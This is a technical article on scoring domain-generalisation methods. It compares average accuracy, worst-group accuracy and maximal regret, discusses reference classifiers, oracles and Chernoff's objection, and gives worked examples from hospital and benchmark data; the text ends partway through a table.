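# Maximal regret as a score for domain generalisation, compared with average and worst-group accuracy

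## Domain generalisation and three ways to summarise its results

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of using data from several sources to build a predictor that also works on data from unseen sources. Hospitals are the usual example, since a system trained on one hospital's data often fails at other health centres. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) lists similar trouble with self-driving cars in unfamiliar light and weather. To compare solutions, researchers have to test each one in several places and combine its accuracies into one score. The two common scores are the average accuracy and the worst accuracy. A third, maximal regret, measures how far a predictor falls short of the best classifier for each place and takes the largest shortfall.

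### Environments, risk and accuracy

An environment, which many papers call a domain, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. It can be a hospital, a time period or a single camera trap, as in the wildlife photographs that *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses as an example. Environments can differ in their inputs, as when one hospital treats older patients, or in the relation between input and label, as when doctors at two hospitals apply different standards to the same scan. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) allows for both differences at once.

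The predictor learns from labelled data from the training environments and is evaluated on data from the test environments. The developer sees no data from the test environments beforehand, not even unlabelled inputs. (If unlabelled inputs were available, the problem would be domain adaptation.) *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the goal as a predictor that works in all possible environments, of which the training environments are a finite part, though an actual test covers only a handful of environments.

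Write $P_e$ for the distribution in environment $e$, $f$ for the predictor and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error of a prediction. The risk of $f$ in $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the risk $R_e(f)$ is the probability of an error, and accuracy is $A_e(f) = 1 - R_e(f)$. A tester estimates accuracy by the share of a sample from $e$ that $f$ labels correctly.

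The expectation is taken over one environment, so a predictor tested in ten hospitals has ten accuracies. Pooling all the patients would give a single number, but that number would depend on how many patients each hospital contributed. The ten accuracies alone don't always determine which of two predictors is better. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) show this formally in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*. If one predictor beats another only when its risk is no higher under every distribution considered, the resulting order is incomplete, so some pairs can't be ranked. Ranking those pairs requires deciding how much a loss in one environment weighs against a gain in another, and a summary score includes such a decision.

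### The scores in formulas

Let $T$ be the set of test environments and $m$ their number. Average accuracy is the unweighted mean,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e\in T} A_e(f).$$

The unweighted mean counts every environment equally, however many examples each one has. Eastwood and colleagues write the matching training objective as the expected risk in an environment drawn at random from a distribution over environments. The unweighted mean is the case where all tested environments are equally likely.

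Worst-environment accuracy is the lowest entry in the list, $\min_{e\in T} A_e(f)$. A predictor can raise this score only by becoming more accurate in the environment where it is least accurate.

Maximal regret needs one more ingredient, a reference classifier $f_e^*$ for each environment, whose accuracy there stands for the best attainable. Different choices of reference give different scores. The simplest choice in principle is the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible risk in that environment. The regret of $f$ in $e$ is its risk minus the reference classifier's risk, and maximal regret is the largest such gap:

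$$\max_{e\in T}\big[R_e(f) - R_e(f_e^*)\big] = \max_{e\in T}\big[A_e(f_e^*) - A_e(f)\big].$$

A lower score is better. When the Bayes classifier is the reference, a score of zero means that no classifier could do better than $f$ in any test environment.

The subtraction matters because some environments are harder than others for reasons that no predictor can overcome, such as blurred scans or unreliable labels. Freni and colleagues show this for regression with numerical labels and squared-error loss. The risk in an environment is then the variance of the noise plus the mean squared distance between the predictor and the environment's own regression function. The noisiest environment can therefore have the highest risk whichever predictor is used. Regret subtracts the noise variance, leaving only the mean squared distance.

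*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small numerical example with two data sources. The first always produces 0.1, and the second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, with mean 0.5. The task is to estimate the mean under squared error, using either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both sources. The estimate 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the highest risk selects 0.6 (0.26 against 0.29), although it is far off for the first source and barely better for the coin. Most of the coin's risk is noise, since no estimate can bring it below 0.25. Minimising the largest regret, measured against the better of the two estimates in each source, selects 0.3 (0.03 against 0.21). Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which the worst-case choice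 looks more sensible, so this example does not prove that regret is always the better criterion.

### An invented example with two hospitals

Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 95% in hospital A and 70% in hospital B, where the images are poor. Three algorithms, P, Q and R, each produce one predictor, and a tester tries each predictor in both hospitals.

| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average | Worst environment | Regret in A | Regret in B | Maximal regret |
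|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 95 | 70 | | | | | |
| P | 80 | 68 | 74 | **68** | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| Q | 90 | 64 | 77 | 64 | 5 | 6 | **6** |
| R | 94 | 61 | **77.5** | 61 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

A different algorithm ranks first on each score. R has the highest average accuracy, narrowly ahead of Q, because it is four points more accurate than Q in A and three points less accurate in B. P has the highest worst-environment accuracy. All three algorithms do worst in B, so their results in A don't affect this score, even though P misclassifies 15 more patients in every hundred there than the best classifier would. Q has the lowest maximal regret because it falls five points short of the best classifier in one hospital and six in the other, while P and R each fall more than six points short in one of them.

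Each choice suits a different aim. R is best if A and B treat equal numbers of patients and only the total number of correct diagnoses matters. P is best if the aim is to guarantee the highest minimum accuracy. Q is best if the aim is to give neither hospital much reason to replace the shared predictor with its own. The choice of Q depends on the figures in the first row, though. If a better classifier could reach 90% in B, the three maximal regrets would be 22, 26 and 29, and P would come first by maximal regret too.

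### Where the regret criterion comes from

The two cautious scores come from statistical decision theory. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, developed the theory of the minimax rule, which chooses the decision whose largest expected loss over the possible states of the world is smallest. Leonard Savage's article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is the usual reference for the variant with regret, which first subtracts from each loss the loss of the best decision in that state. If environments are the states and predictors are the decisions, Wald's rule picks P in the example and Savage's picks Q. Savage later became more critical of minimax reasoning in general. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics and gave personal probabilities the central role instead. Someone who holds such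 probabilities about where a predictor will be used would take an average weighted by them.

### Groups and environments

Worst-group accuracy looks like worst-environment accuracy, but the units are different. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide a single dataset into groups by the label $y$ and some attribute $a$ that tends to accompany it. In their bird photographs the label is waterbird or landbird and the attribute is a background of water or land, which makes four groups. Of the 4,795 training photographs only 56 show a waterbird on land. With $G$ for the set of groups and $A_g(f)$ for the accuracy within group $g$, worst-group accuracy is

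$$\min_{g\in G} A_g(f).$$

Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that an average hides. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on the bird photographs overall, but 60.0% in its worst group. On a task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits, overall accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues instead trained to improve performance on the worst group and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on the portraits rose to 88.3% and overall accuracy fell to 91.8%. Their overall accuracy is an average over examples, so larger groups count for more than they would in an unweighted mean over environments.

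An environment is a source of data and usually contains several groups. Two hospitals can count as different environments just because they contain the same groups in different proportions. A label-attribute group contains only one label, so a rule that always predicts that label is perfectly accurate within it. If that rule is the reference classifier, regret in a group equals the error rate, and maximal regret over groups gives the same ranking as worst-group accuracy. The two scores can rank classifiers differently only where the best attainable accuracy varies, as it does between environments.

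### What benchmarks report

The best-known benchmark for domain generalisation is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with seven image datasets and fourteen algorithms. For each dataset, they held out each environment in turn, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the one held out. Their main figure is the average of these accuracies. They trained about 58,000 models, and no algorithm beat plain training on the pooled data by more than one point of average accuracy.

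Their own tables show how much can depend on that choice of summary. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, each serving as an environment. Standard training scored 97.7, 64.3, 73.4 and 74.6 on the four; an earlier method called G2DM had scored 95.5, 67.6, 69.4 and 71.1. Standard training leads on average, 77.5 to 75.9, while G2DM leads in the worst environment, 67.6 to 64.3. The comparison is loose because it sets a new run beside a published result, and some of the earlier work used smaller networks. Either method could have the lower maximal regret, which can't be calculated from the table because it doesn't give the best attainable accuracy for each environment.

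Later leaderboards still mostly used averages. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) revised the DomainBed procedure but still ranked ten algorithms by average accuracy over five datasets. It also criticised the standard procedure for testing each trained model in only one environment. Under that procedure, the four accuracies in a row of results come from four different models, so the lowest accuracy, or a maximal regret computed from the row, describes the algorithm rather than any single model. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model in several environments, and they held out two at a time on the two datasets that have six.

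Average accuracy also influences which models are tested. Developers try many settings of an algorithm, and a standard way to choose one is by accuracy on held-out data pooled from the training environments. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that selecting by average accuracy can substantially reduce worst-group accuracy. A benchmark that reported maximal regret but kept this selection method would still be testing models chosen for their average accuracy.

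Work on sudden failures in rare groups has largely followed Sagawa and colleagues in reporting worst-group accuracy alongside the average. Researchers who propose a new training goal often report a score that matches it. Eastwood and colleagues assess performance at chosen quantiles of the risk over environments, and Singh and colleagues report maximal regret alongside the accuracy in each environment. In late 2025, Freni and colleagues compared regression methods on real data by worst-case prediction.

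### Training methods in one sentence each

Singh and colleagues compare their own method with, among others, these seven:

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over all training examples and ignores which environment each came from.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest risk over the training groups or environments.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.
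- Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) adds a penalty for unequal risks across the training environments.
- Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between environments in the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training adjusts the predictor.
- Empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM) estimates the distribution of risk over environments and minimises a chosen quantile of it, such as the level that 90% of environments stay below.
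- Spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large output values, so that a network does not settle on one dominant feature and neglect the rest.

None of the seven directly minimises the largest regret. IRM comes closest under one interpretation, described by Agarwal and Zhang, in which it minimises risk on the pooled training data while keeping regret below a small tolerance in every training environment.

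## Which classifier regret is measured against

In the example with two hospitals, raising the best attainable accuracy in hospital B from 70% to 90% changed the predictor with the lowest maximal regret from Q to P, although the predictors themselves stayed the same. The best attainable accuracy comes from the reference classifier. Researchers have used several kinds of reference classifier, which require different data, and some use information about the test environment that the tested predictor never had.

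### The Bayes classifier

With 0-1 loss, the Bayes classifier for environment $e$ gives each input the label that is most probable for that input in $e$:

$$f_e^{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \arg\max_y P_e(Y=y \mid X=x).$$

No classifier has a lower risk in $e$ than the Bayes classifier for $e$, so regret measured against the Bayes classifier is never negative and is at least as large as regret measured against any other reference.

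Each environment has its own Bayes classifier, which can use relations that hold only there, an advantage no fixed predictor can match. Suppose hospital A scans its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. The Bayes classifier for A uses the mark. A developer with no data from A can't know about the mark, but their predictor's regret in A still includes the accuracy lost by ignoring it.

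Computing the Bayes classifier requires the probability of each label given each input, which nobody knows for real scans or photographs. Researchers can calculate it when they generate the data themselves, as with handwritten digits coloured according to known probabilities. On real data, they can measure a trained model's accuracy but cannot rule out that another classifier would do better. Apart from sampling error, regret measured against a trained model is therefore only a lower bound on regret measured against the Bayes classifier.

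### The best classifier in a model class

Agarwal and Zhang use a less demanding reference. They start from a model class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of predictors that the developer is willing to consider, such as all linear classifiers or all possible weights of one neural network. Regret in $e$ is then

$$R_e(f) - \inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(g),$$

where the infimum is the lowest risk that members of the class reach or approach. The choice of the best member still depends on $e$, so this reference also has information that the tested predictor lacks. But it has the same structural limits as the tested predictor. If $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, its regret can't be negative.

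Adding and subtracting the risk of the best member connects the two definitions:

$$R_e(f) - R_e(f_e^{\text{Bayes}}) = \underbrace{R_e(f) - \inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(g)}_{\text{regret to the best in the class}} + \underbrace{\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(g) - R_e(f_e^{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{approximation gap of the class}}.$$

The approximation gap is the accuracy lost by restricting the choice to $\mathcal{F}$. It doesn't depend on $f$, so within one environment both references rank the predictors in the same order. The order by maximal regret across environments can change, because the gap may be larger in one environment than in another. In the hospital example, suppose the highest accuracies in the class are 95% in A and 70% in B, while the Bayes classifier reaches 95% in A and 90% in B. The gap is then zero in A and 20 points in B. Q has the lowest maximal regret against the best in the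 class, but P has the lowest against the Bayes classifier. If the network was too small for the images in B, regret to the best in the class doesn't count a fault that the developer could have fixed.

Agarwal and Zhang allow for classes that don't contain the best possible model. When the class does contain it, the gap is zero and regret measures only how far the predictor is from that model. Freni and colleagues use the same definition for regression. They also describe an older criterion that measures how much a predictor improves, in each environment, on a null model that doesn't use the inputs. This criterion doesn't require an estimate of the best attainable risk.

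A similar split exists in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by collecting rewards. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) divide an agent into an encoder, which turns images into features, and a head, which chooses actions from the features. In their worked example with three states, the best possible agent collects an expected discounted reward of 4.263. An agent with a flawed encoder and the best head for it collects 3.992, and one with the same encoder and a flawed head collects 3.680. The encoder accounts for a regret of 0.271 and the head for 0.312. In experiments on a maze and the video game Pong, they estimated the best head by freezing the encoder and retraining the head.

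Freezing the encoder restricts the model class, and each algorithm has its own encoder. Regret to the best head on those frozen features is therefore useful for finding the source of an error but unsuitable for ranking algorithms, which requires one model class for all of them. An algorithm with useless features would have almost no regret by this measure, since no head could do well with them.

### A model trained in the test environment

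On real data, testers approximate the best attainable accuracy by training a model on labelled data from the test environment. Researchers often call this model an oracle because it uses data that the developer doesn't have in domain generalisation. Like the Bayes classifier, it can learn relations specific to that environment, including accidental ones.

Regret to a local model is what a hospital loses by using a shared predictor instead of one trained on its own patients. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, point out that a hospital could easily train such a local model. They found that very few benchmarks included this alternative, and that in their own tests it was better than domain generalisation in almost all cases.

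The estimate takes these steps:

1. Split the labelled data from each test environment into parts for training, tuning and scoring. The developer of the tested predictor sees none of them.
2. Train several candidate references on the training part. If the aim is to estimate the best in a class, they should come from that class.
3. Choose among the candidates by their accuracy on the tuning part.
4. Run the chosen reference and the tested predictor on the same scoring examples, and subtract.
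5. Repeat this for every test environment and take the largest difference.

For accuracy, regret is the reference's accuracy minus the tested predictor's. Of $n$ scoring examples, let $b$ be the number that only the tested predictor gets wrong and $c$ the number that only the reference gets wrong. Examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the estimated regret is $(b-c)/n$.

Testing both models on the same examples makes the regret estimate more precise. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the predictor misclassifies 150 and the reference misclassifies 100, including 80 that both misclassify. Then the predictor alone misclassifies 70 patients ($b$) and the reference alone misclassifies 20 ($c$), so the regret is 5 points with a standard error of about 0.9. If the models were tested on separate samples of 1,000 patients each, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

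### When the reference has too little data

A larger scoring sample doesn't help if the reference itself is poor. Write $\hat{g}_e$ for the trained reference and $f_e^*$ for the best classifier that it is meant to approximate. Even with unlimited scoring data, the tester measures

$$R_e(f) - R_e(\hat{g}_e) = \big[R_e(f) - R_e(f_e^*)\big] - \big[R_e(\hat{g}_e) - R_e(f_e^*)\big],$$

which is the true regret minus the reference's own regret. If the best attainable accuracy is 90% and the predictor reaches 84%, the true regret is 6 points. A reference trained on too few patients might reach only 82%, and the estimate would be −2. Negative regret usually means that the reference is weak, unless it comes from sampling error or the tested predictor lies outside the reference's model class.

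The reference's shortfall can also change which algorithm scores best, because environments differ in how much data they have. Suppose the reference falls 5 points short in a small hospital and 1 point short in a large one. Algorithm S has true regrets of 8 in the small hospital and 6 in the large one, and algorithm T has 4 and 7. T therefore has the lower maximal regret, 7 against 8. But the estimated regrets are 3 and 5 for S and −1 and 6 for T, so S appears better, with a maximum of 5 against 6. The estimates understate regret more in the small hospital, although hospitals with little data may most need a shared predictor.

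Picking the reference by its accuracy on the scoring examples pushes the estimate upwards, because the winning candidate's accuracy on those examples is partly luck. Taking the largest of several noisy differences also tends to give too high a figure, even when each difference is right on average.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, report a clear case of a weak reference. They used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. They used three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. They froze the features of a network trained on ordinary photographs and fitted only a linear head to the hospital images. As a reference, they fitted a head by logistic regression on data from the unseen hospitals and scored it on separate images from those hospitals.

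The reference had an error of 12.3% in the validation hospital and 6.2% in the test hospital. A head trained in the standard way on the three training hospitals, without a penalty on large weights, had errors of 9.7% and 7.0%. Its regret was therefore −2.6 points in the validation hospital and 0.8 in the test hospital, even though the reference was meant to be a lower bound on the error. Galstyan and colleagues warn that logistic regression may miss the best head. The reference may also not have been purely local. In their results table, they describe it as a head fitted to the training and unseen hospitals together, but in the text they give the same two figures for a head fitted to unseen data alone.

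### Oracles in a clinical study

Zhang and colleagues tested eight training methods and two oracles on hospital data. One task was to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of the stay. The data covered 30,680 patients in the United States, divided by region. The researchers trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast, validated on those with no recorded region, and used the South as the test environment. The other two tasks used chest X-rays from four public datasets, with the Spanish dataset PadChest as the test environment. In one, the model predicted eight labels, and in the other it predicted only pneumonia.

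One oracle learned only from the test environment's training split, and the other from the pooled training splits of all environments. For each method, the researchers tried ten random settings, kept the best, and repeated this five times. They reported AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so the regrets below are differences in AUROC, not accuracy. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the eight methods, the table shows only empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

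| Task | Local oracle | Pooled oracle | ERM | Regret to local oracle | Regret to pooled oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.879 | −0.027 | −0.001 |
| Eight X-ray labels | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Pneumonia | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.718 | 0.123 | 0.094 |

On the intensive care data, ERM did better than the local oracle without having seen any patients from the South. Zhang and colleagues infer that the South probably wasn't a new environment in any way that mattered for the task. The amount of data may also have contributed, since the local oracle had only a share of the South's 10,827 patients to learn from, while the three training regions had about 18,000 in all. Adding patients from elsewhere raised the oracle's score from 0.852 to 0.878, so 0.852 can't have been the best attainable in the South.

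Pooling sometimes gives the weaker reference. For pneumonia, the local oracle was better by 0.029, perhaps because PadChest alone has almost 100,000 frontal images and pneumonia labels may follow different conventions elsewhere. A tester who builds both oracles can use whichever does better on the tuning data in each environment. Against the local oracle, the eight methods' regrets on pneumonia ranged from 0.085 for CORAL to 0.241 for MLDG. CORAL aligns the mean and covariance of the features across environments, and MLDG simulates unseen environments during training.

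### An invariant oracle

A local oracle can improve its accuracy by using accidental relations, which domain generalisation methods often try to avoid. An invariant oracle is the best predictor among those that use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, so it excludes accidental relations. The tester has to know which features these are to build an invariant oracle, while the tested predictor has to infer them from the training environments, which may not vary enough to reveal them.

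Zhang and colleagues came close to such a reference by adding a feature to the intensive care data. The feature was a copy of the outcome, flipped with a probability that varied by region. In the three training regions the probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the feature predicted the outcome well. In the South the probability was 0.9, so the feature was usually wrong.

ERM relied on the extra feature and scored 0.305 in the South, far below chance. The local oracle learned the reversed relation and scored 0.963, while ERM trained without the feature scored 0.879. The misled model's regret is therefore 0.658 against the local oracle and 0.574 against the model without the feature. A predictor that learned to ignore the feature completely could match the 0.879, which would give it no regret against the model without the feature but 0.084 against the local oracle.

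The choice of reference depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher testing whether a method found the stable features should use the invariant reference. A hospital choosing between a shared predictor and its own model should use the local one, at least if it expects the local relation to last. Zhang and colleagues warn that their local oracle depends entirely on the added feature and would transfer very poorly.

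Regret to an invariant oracle can be negative even when the tester has estimated the oracle perfectly, because a predictor may use an unstable feature that happens to help in the test environment. The model without the added feature is not a perfect invariant oracle, since some of the original features may also relate differently to the outcome in each region.

### The best of the algorithms compared

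The easiest reference to compute is the highest accuracy that any of the compared algorithms reached in each environment. It requires only the table of results, with no extra data or training. Its only advantage over the tested predictors is that it is chosen after the results are known, so it can come from a different algorithm in each environment. Regret against this reference is never negative, but it doesn't reflect weaknesses that all the algorithms share.

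With this reference, standard training would have a maximal regret of 3.3 points on the VLCS results discussed earlier, because it falls short of G2DM only on the second dataset. G2DM would have a maximal regret of 4.0 points, from the third dataset, so standard training would rank higher. Adding a third method to the comparison could reverse that order if the method scored more than 68.3% on the second dataset, even if it did badly on the other three.

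An invented example shows the reversal. Algorithm A has accuracies of 90% and 60% in two environments, and B has 70% and 75%. A third algorithm, C, is added later, with 50% and 85%.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Maximal regret, A and B only | Maximal regret, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | **15** | 25 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 20 | **20** |
| C | 50 | 85 | | 40 |

Before C is added, the best accuracies are 90% in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. A is 15 points short in environment 2 and B is 20 points short in environment 1, so A ranks first. C raises the best accuracy in environment 2 to 85%. A is now 25 points short there, while B's largest shortfall is still 20 points in environment 1. B therefore moves ahead of A, although their accuracies haven't changed and C ranks last.

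Adding C doesn't change A's lead in average accuracy (75% to 72.5%) or B's lead in worst-environment accuracy (70% to 60%). Average regret subtracts the same amount from every algorithm, so it ranks them exactly as average accuracy does. Subtracting a reference is therefore not enough to cause a reversal. Maximal regret reverses the ranking because C raises the reference only in environment 2, where A already has its largest shortfall. B's shortfall there also grows, from 0 to 10 points, but its maximum regret stays at 20 points, its shortfall in environment 1.

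Agarwal and Zhang's definition has the same property if the model class is a short list of candidates. In one of their examples, three functions have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Their maximal regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, so the second function is narrowly the best. If the first function is removed from the list, the lowest risk on the first distribution rises to 0.5. The third function then has the lowest maximal regret, at just above 0, while the second function's remains 0.5.

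### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954 as his third objection to minimax regret. He thought an undesirable option shouldn't affect the choice among the others, a condition decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that the economist Ken Binmore endorsed Chernoff's view, but Manski doesn't consider it a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret.

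*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats it as well known that minimax regret violates the condition. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret and is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. The same work points out that maximising the worst expected payoff never leads to such a change. Similarly, adding a classifier to the comparison never changes the order of the others by worst-environment accuracy.

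*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) studies the practical consequences for public planning, where regret is the extra cost of a plan compared with the best available plan for each scenario. It warns that firms competing for a project could exploit the rule by influencing which options are considered. On a leaderboard, the developer of B could gain first place by also submitting C.

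They also note that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three algorithms have accuracies of (90, 80, 70), (70, 90, 80) and (80, 70, 90) in three environments, and regret in each environment is measured against the better of the two algorithms being compared. The first algorithm then beats the second, with a maximal regret of 10 points against 20. By the same margin, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

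The criterion still has some merit. In a simulation with two equally likely scenarios and three plans with random costs, Anderson and Zachary found that minimising the largest regret gave an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for minimising the largest cost. C also has some relevance in the example above, because it shows that 85% is attainable in environment 2. Anyone who assumed that the limit there was 75% would rate A too highly.

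Theorists have therefore replaced Chernoff's condition with a weaker one that minimax regret does satisfy. It says that adding new options can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every state of the world, one of the old options is still among the best. A new option may still be chosen over all the old ones. So in a benchmark, an entrant that sets no record in any environment doesn't change the others' regrets. C reverses the ranking only because it sets a record in environment 2. Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret from the mean or median of the options, but an entrant can shift a mean without setting any record.

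A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the reference accuracies before the comparison. Suppose they are 92% and 88%. A then has a maximal regret of 28 and B has 22, whether or not C takes part. Each score depends only on the algorithm's own accuracies and the fixed references, so circles are impossible too. The tester still has to justify the references, because changing them to 92% and 77% would give A 17 and B 22, reversing the order. If a later entrant exceeds a reference, its regret in that environment is negative, and the benchmark's maintainers should raise the reference and recalculate every score. This may also change the order, but only because the old reference underestimated the best attainable accuracy.

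## When the three scores agree and when they differ

Once a tester has fixed the reference accuracies, simple algebra shows when maximal regret can rank two algorithms differently from average or worst-group accuracy. If the reference accuracy in environment $e$ is $B_e$ and the tested predictor's accuracy there is $A_e$, the predictor's regret in $e$ is $B_e - A_e$. The results about ranking hold even for poor references, as long as the tester uses the same ones for every algorithm.

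If one predictor is more accurate than another in every test environment, it has the higher average accuracy, the higher worst-environment accuracy and the lower maximal regret. The scores can therefore disagree only when neither predictor is more accurate in every environment.

### Average regret and average accuracy

With $m$ test environments, the average regret is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e (B_e - A_e) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e B_e - \frac{1}{m}\sum_e A_e.$$

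The first term on the right is the same for every algorithm, so the two averages always give the same ranking. This also holds for unequal weights if the tester fixes them in advance. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training a model for groups of patients who have had different medical tests.

The ranking can change only when the tester takes the largest regret instead of the average. If no regret is negative, the largest is at least the average and at most $m$ times the average, where $m$ is the number of environments. With ten environments and an average regret of 1 point, the maximal regret can be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Average accuracy and maximal regret are therefore guaranteed to rank two algorithms in the same order if one has less than a tenth of the other's average regret,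 which is rare.

### Equal reference accuracies

Suppose the reference accuracy is the same number $B$ in every environment. Then

$$\max_e (B - A_e) = B - \min_e A_e.$$

When the reference accuracy is the same in every environment, the environment with the lowest accuracy has the largest regret, so maximal regret ranks algorithms exactly as worst-environment accuracy does. The label-attribute groups described earlier are a special case because the reference accuracy is 100% in each. In regression with squared error, the corresponding condition is that the noise variance is the same in every environment, which Freni and colleagues assume for some of their results. If the model class also contains each environment's own regression function, the highest risk equals the maximal regret plus this shared variance.

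References can differ between environments because of label noise or because some environments have less informative inputs. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups come from the same population, and one has had all the other's tests plus some more, the lowest attainable loss for the group with more tests is no higher than for the other. The proof assumes the model can ignore the extra tests. So the best attainable performance can be worse at a clinic with little equipment than at a large hospital, even if their patients are similar and their labels are equally reliable.

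### Unequal reference accuracies

In general, maximal regret lies between two limits:

$$\min_e B_e - \min_e A_e \;\le\; \max_e (B_e - A_e) \;\le\; \max_e B_e - \min_e A_e.$$

The maximal regret is at least the regret in the environment where the predictor is least accurate. That regret is the environment's reference accuracy, which is at least $\min_e B_e$, minus $\min_e A_e$, so the lower limit is $\min_e B_e - \min_e A_e$. In every environment, the reference accuracy is at most $\max_e B_e$ and the predictor's accuracy is at least $\min_e A_e$, so the upper limit is $\max_e B_e - \min_e A_e$.

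Now compare predictors $f$ and $g$, and suppose that $f$'s worst accuracy is higher than $g$'s by more than $\max_e B_e - \min_e B_e$, the spread of the references. Then

$$\max_e B_e - \min_e A_e(f) \;<\; \min_e B_e - \min_e A_e(g).$$

The left side is the upper bound on $f$'s maximal regret and the right side is the lower bound on $g$'s. So $f$ also has the lower maximal regret, and the two scores agree.

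This threshold can't be made smaller. With reference accuracies of 95% and 70%, as in the two-hospital example, the spread is 25 points. Let $f$ have accuracies of 69% and 70%, and $g$ have 95% and 45%. The worst accuracy of $f$ is 24 points higher than that of $g$, but its maximal regret is also higher, at 26 points compared with 25. If $f$'s accuracy in the first hospital rose to 71%, its worst accuracy would be 25 points higher than $g$'s, and its maximal regret would fall to 24 points, below $g$'s.

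The same argument applies to risks or losses with the signs reversed, and it can be checked against figures from Konti and colleagues. One of their tasks was to predict cardiovascular disease in 17,005 American adults, in three groups: people who only answered a questionnaire, people who also had body measurements, and people who had blood tests as well. The estimated lowest attainable losses for the groups were 0.279, 0.242 and 0.252, a spread of 0.037. Standard training on the features that all three groups share had a lower worst-group loss (0.551) than REMIND, a larger network trained with a form of group DRO (0.561). But REMIND had the lower maximal regret, 0.282 compared with 0.295.

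The study compared seven methods on this task, which makes 21 pairs, and the two scores rank only this pair differently. About half of the pairs differ by more than 0.037 in worst-group loss, so the two scores could not have ranked them differently. The reversal is weak evidence about the two methods, because the figures are averages over ten training runs and the study reports no significance test for this pair.

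The two scores can agree even when the estimated lowest losses vary widely. On heart disease data from four hospitals, these estimates ranged from 0.076 to 0.421, far more than any difference between the methods, yet the two scores ranked all seven methods in the same order. Some of these estimates are doubtful. For the Swiss hospital, which has only 123 patients, a safety margin for sampling error lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.076.

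The lower limit also shows how much worst-environment accuracy a developer can give up by choosing a predictor for its low regret. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) note in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that a decision's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest worst-case loss any single decision can achieve by at most the decision's maximal regret. For accuracy, this follows from the lower limit when the references are the best in the class, because no predictor in the class can then have a worst-environment accuracy above $\min_e B_e$. A predictor with a maximal regret of 6 points is then at most 6 points below the best worst-environment accuracy in the class.

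### Two estimates and unequal noise

Agarwal and Zhang's example with the estimates 0.3 and 0.6 shows how noise can separate the two criteria. For squared error, the risk of an estimate $a$ for a source with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ is

$$(a-\mu)^2 + v.$$

The first source always produces 0.1, so its variance is 0. The fair coin has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The reference risk for each source is the lower of the two risks in its column.

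| | Risk on first source | Risk on coin | Highest risk | Regret on first source | Regret on coin | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.3 | 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
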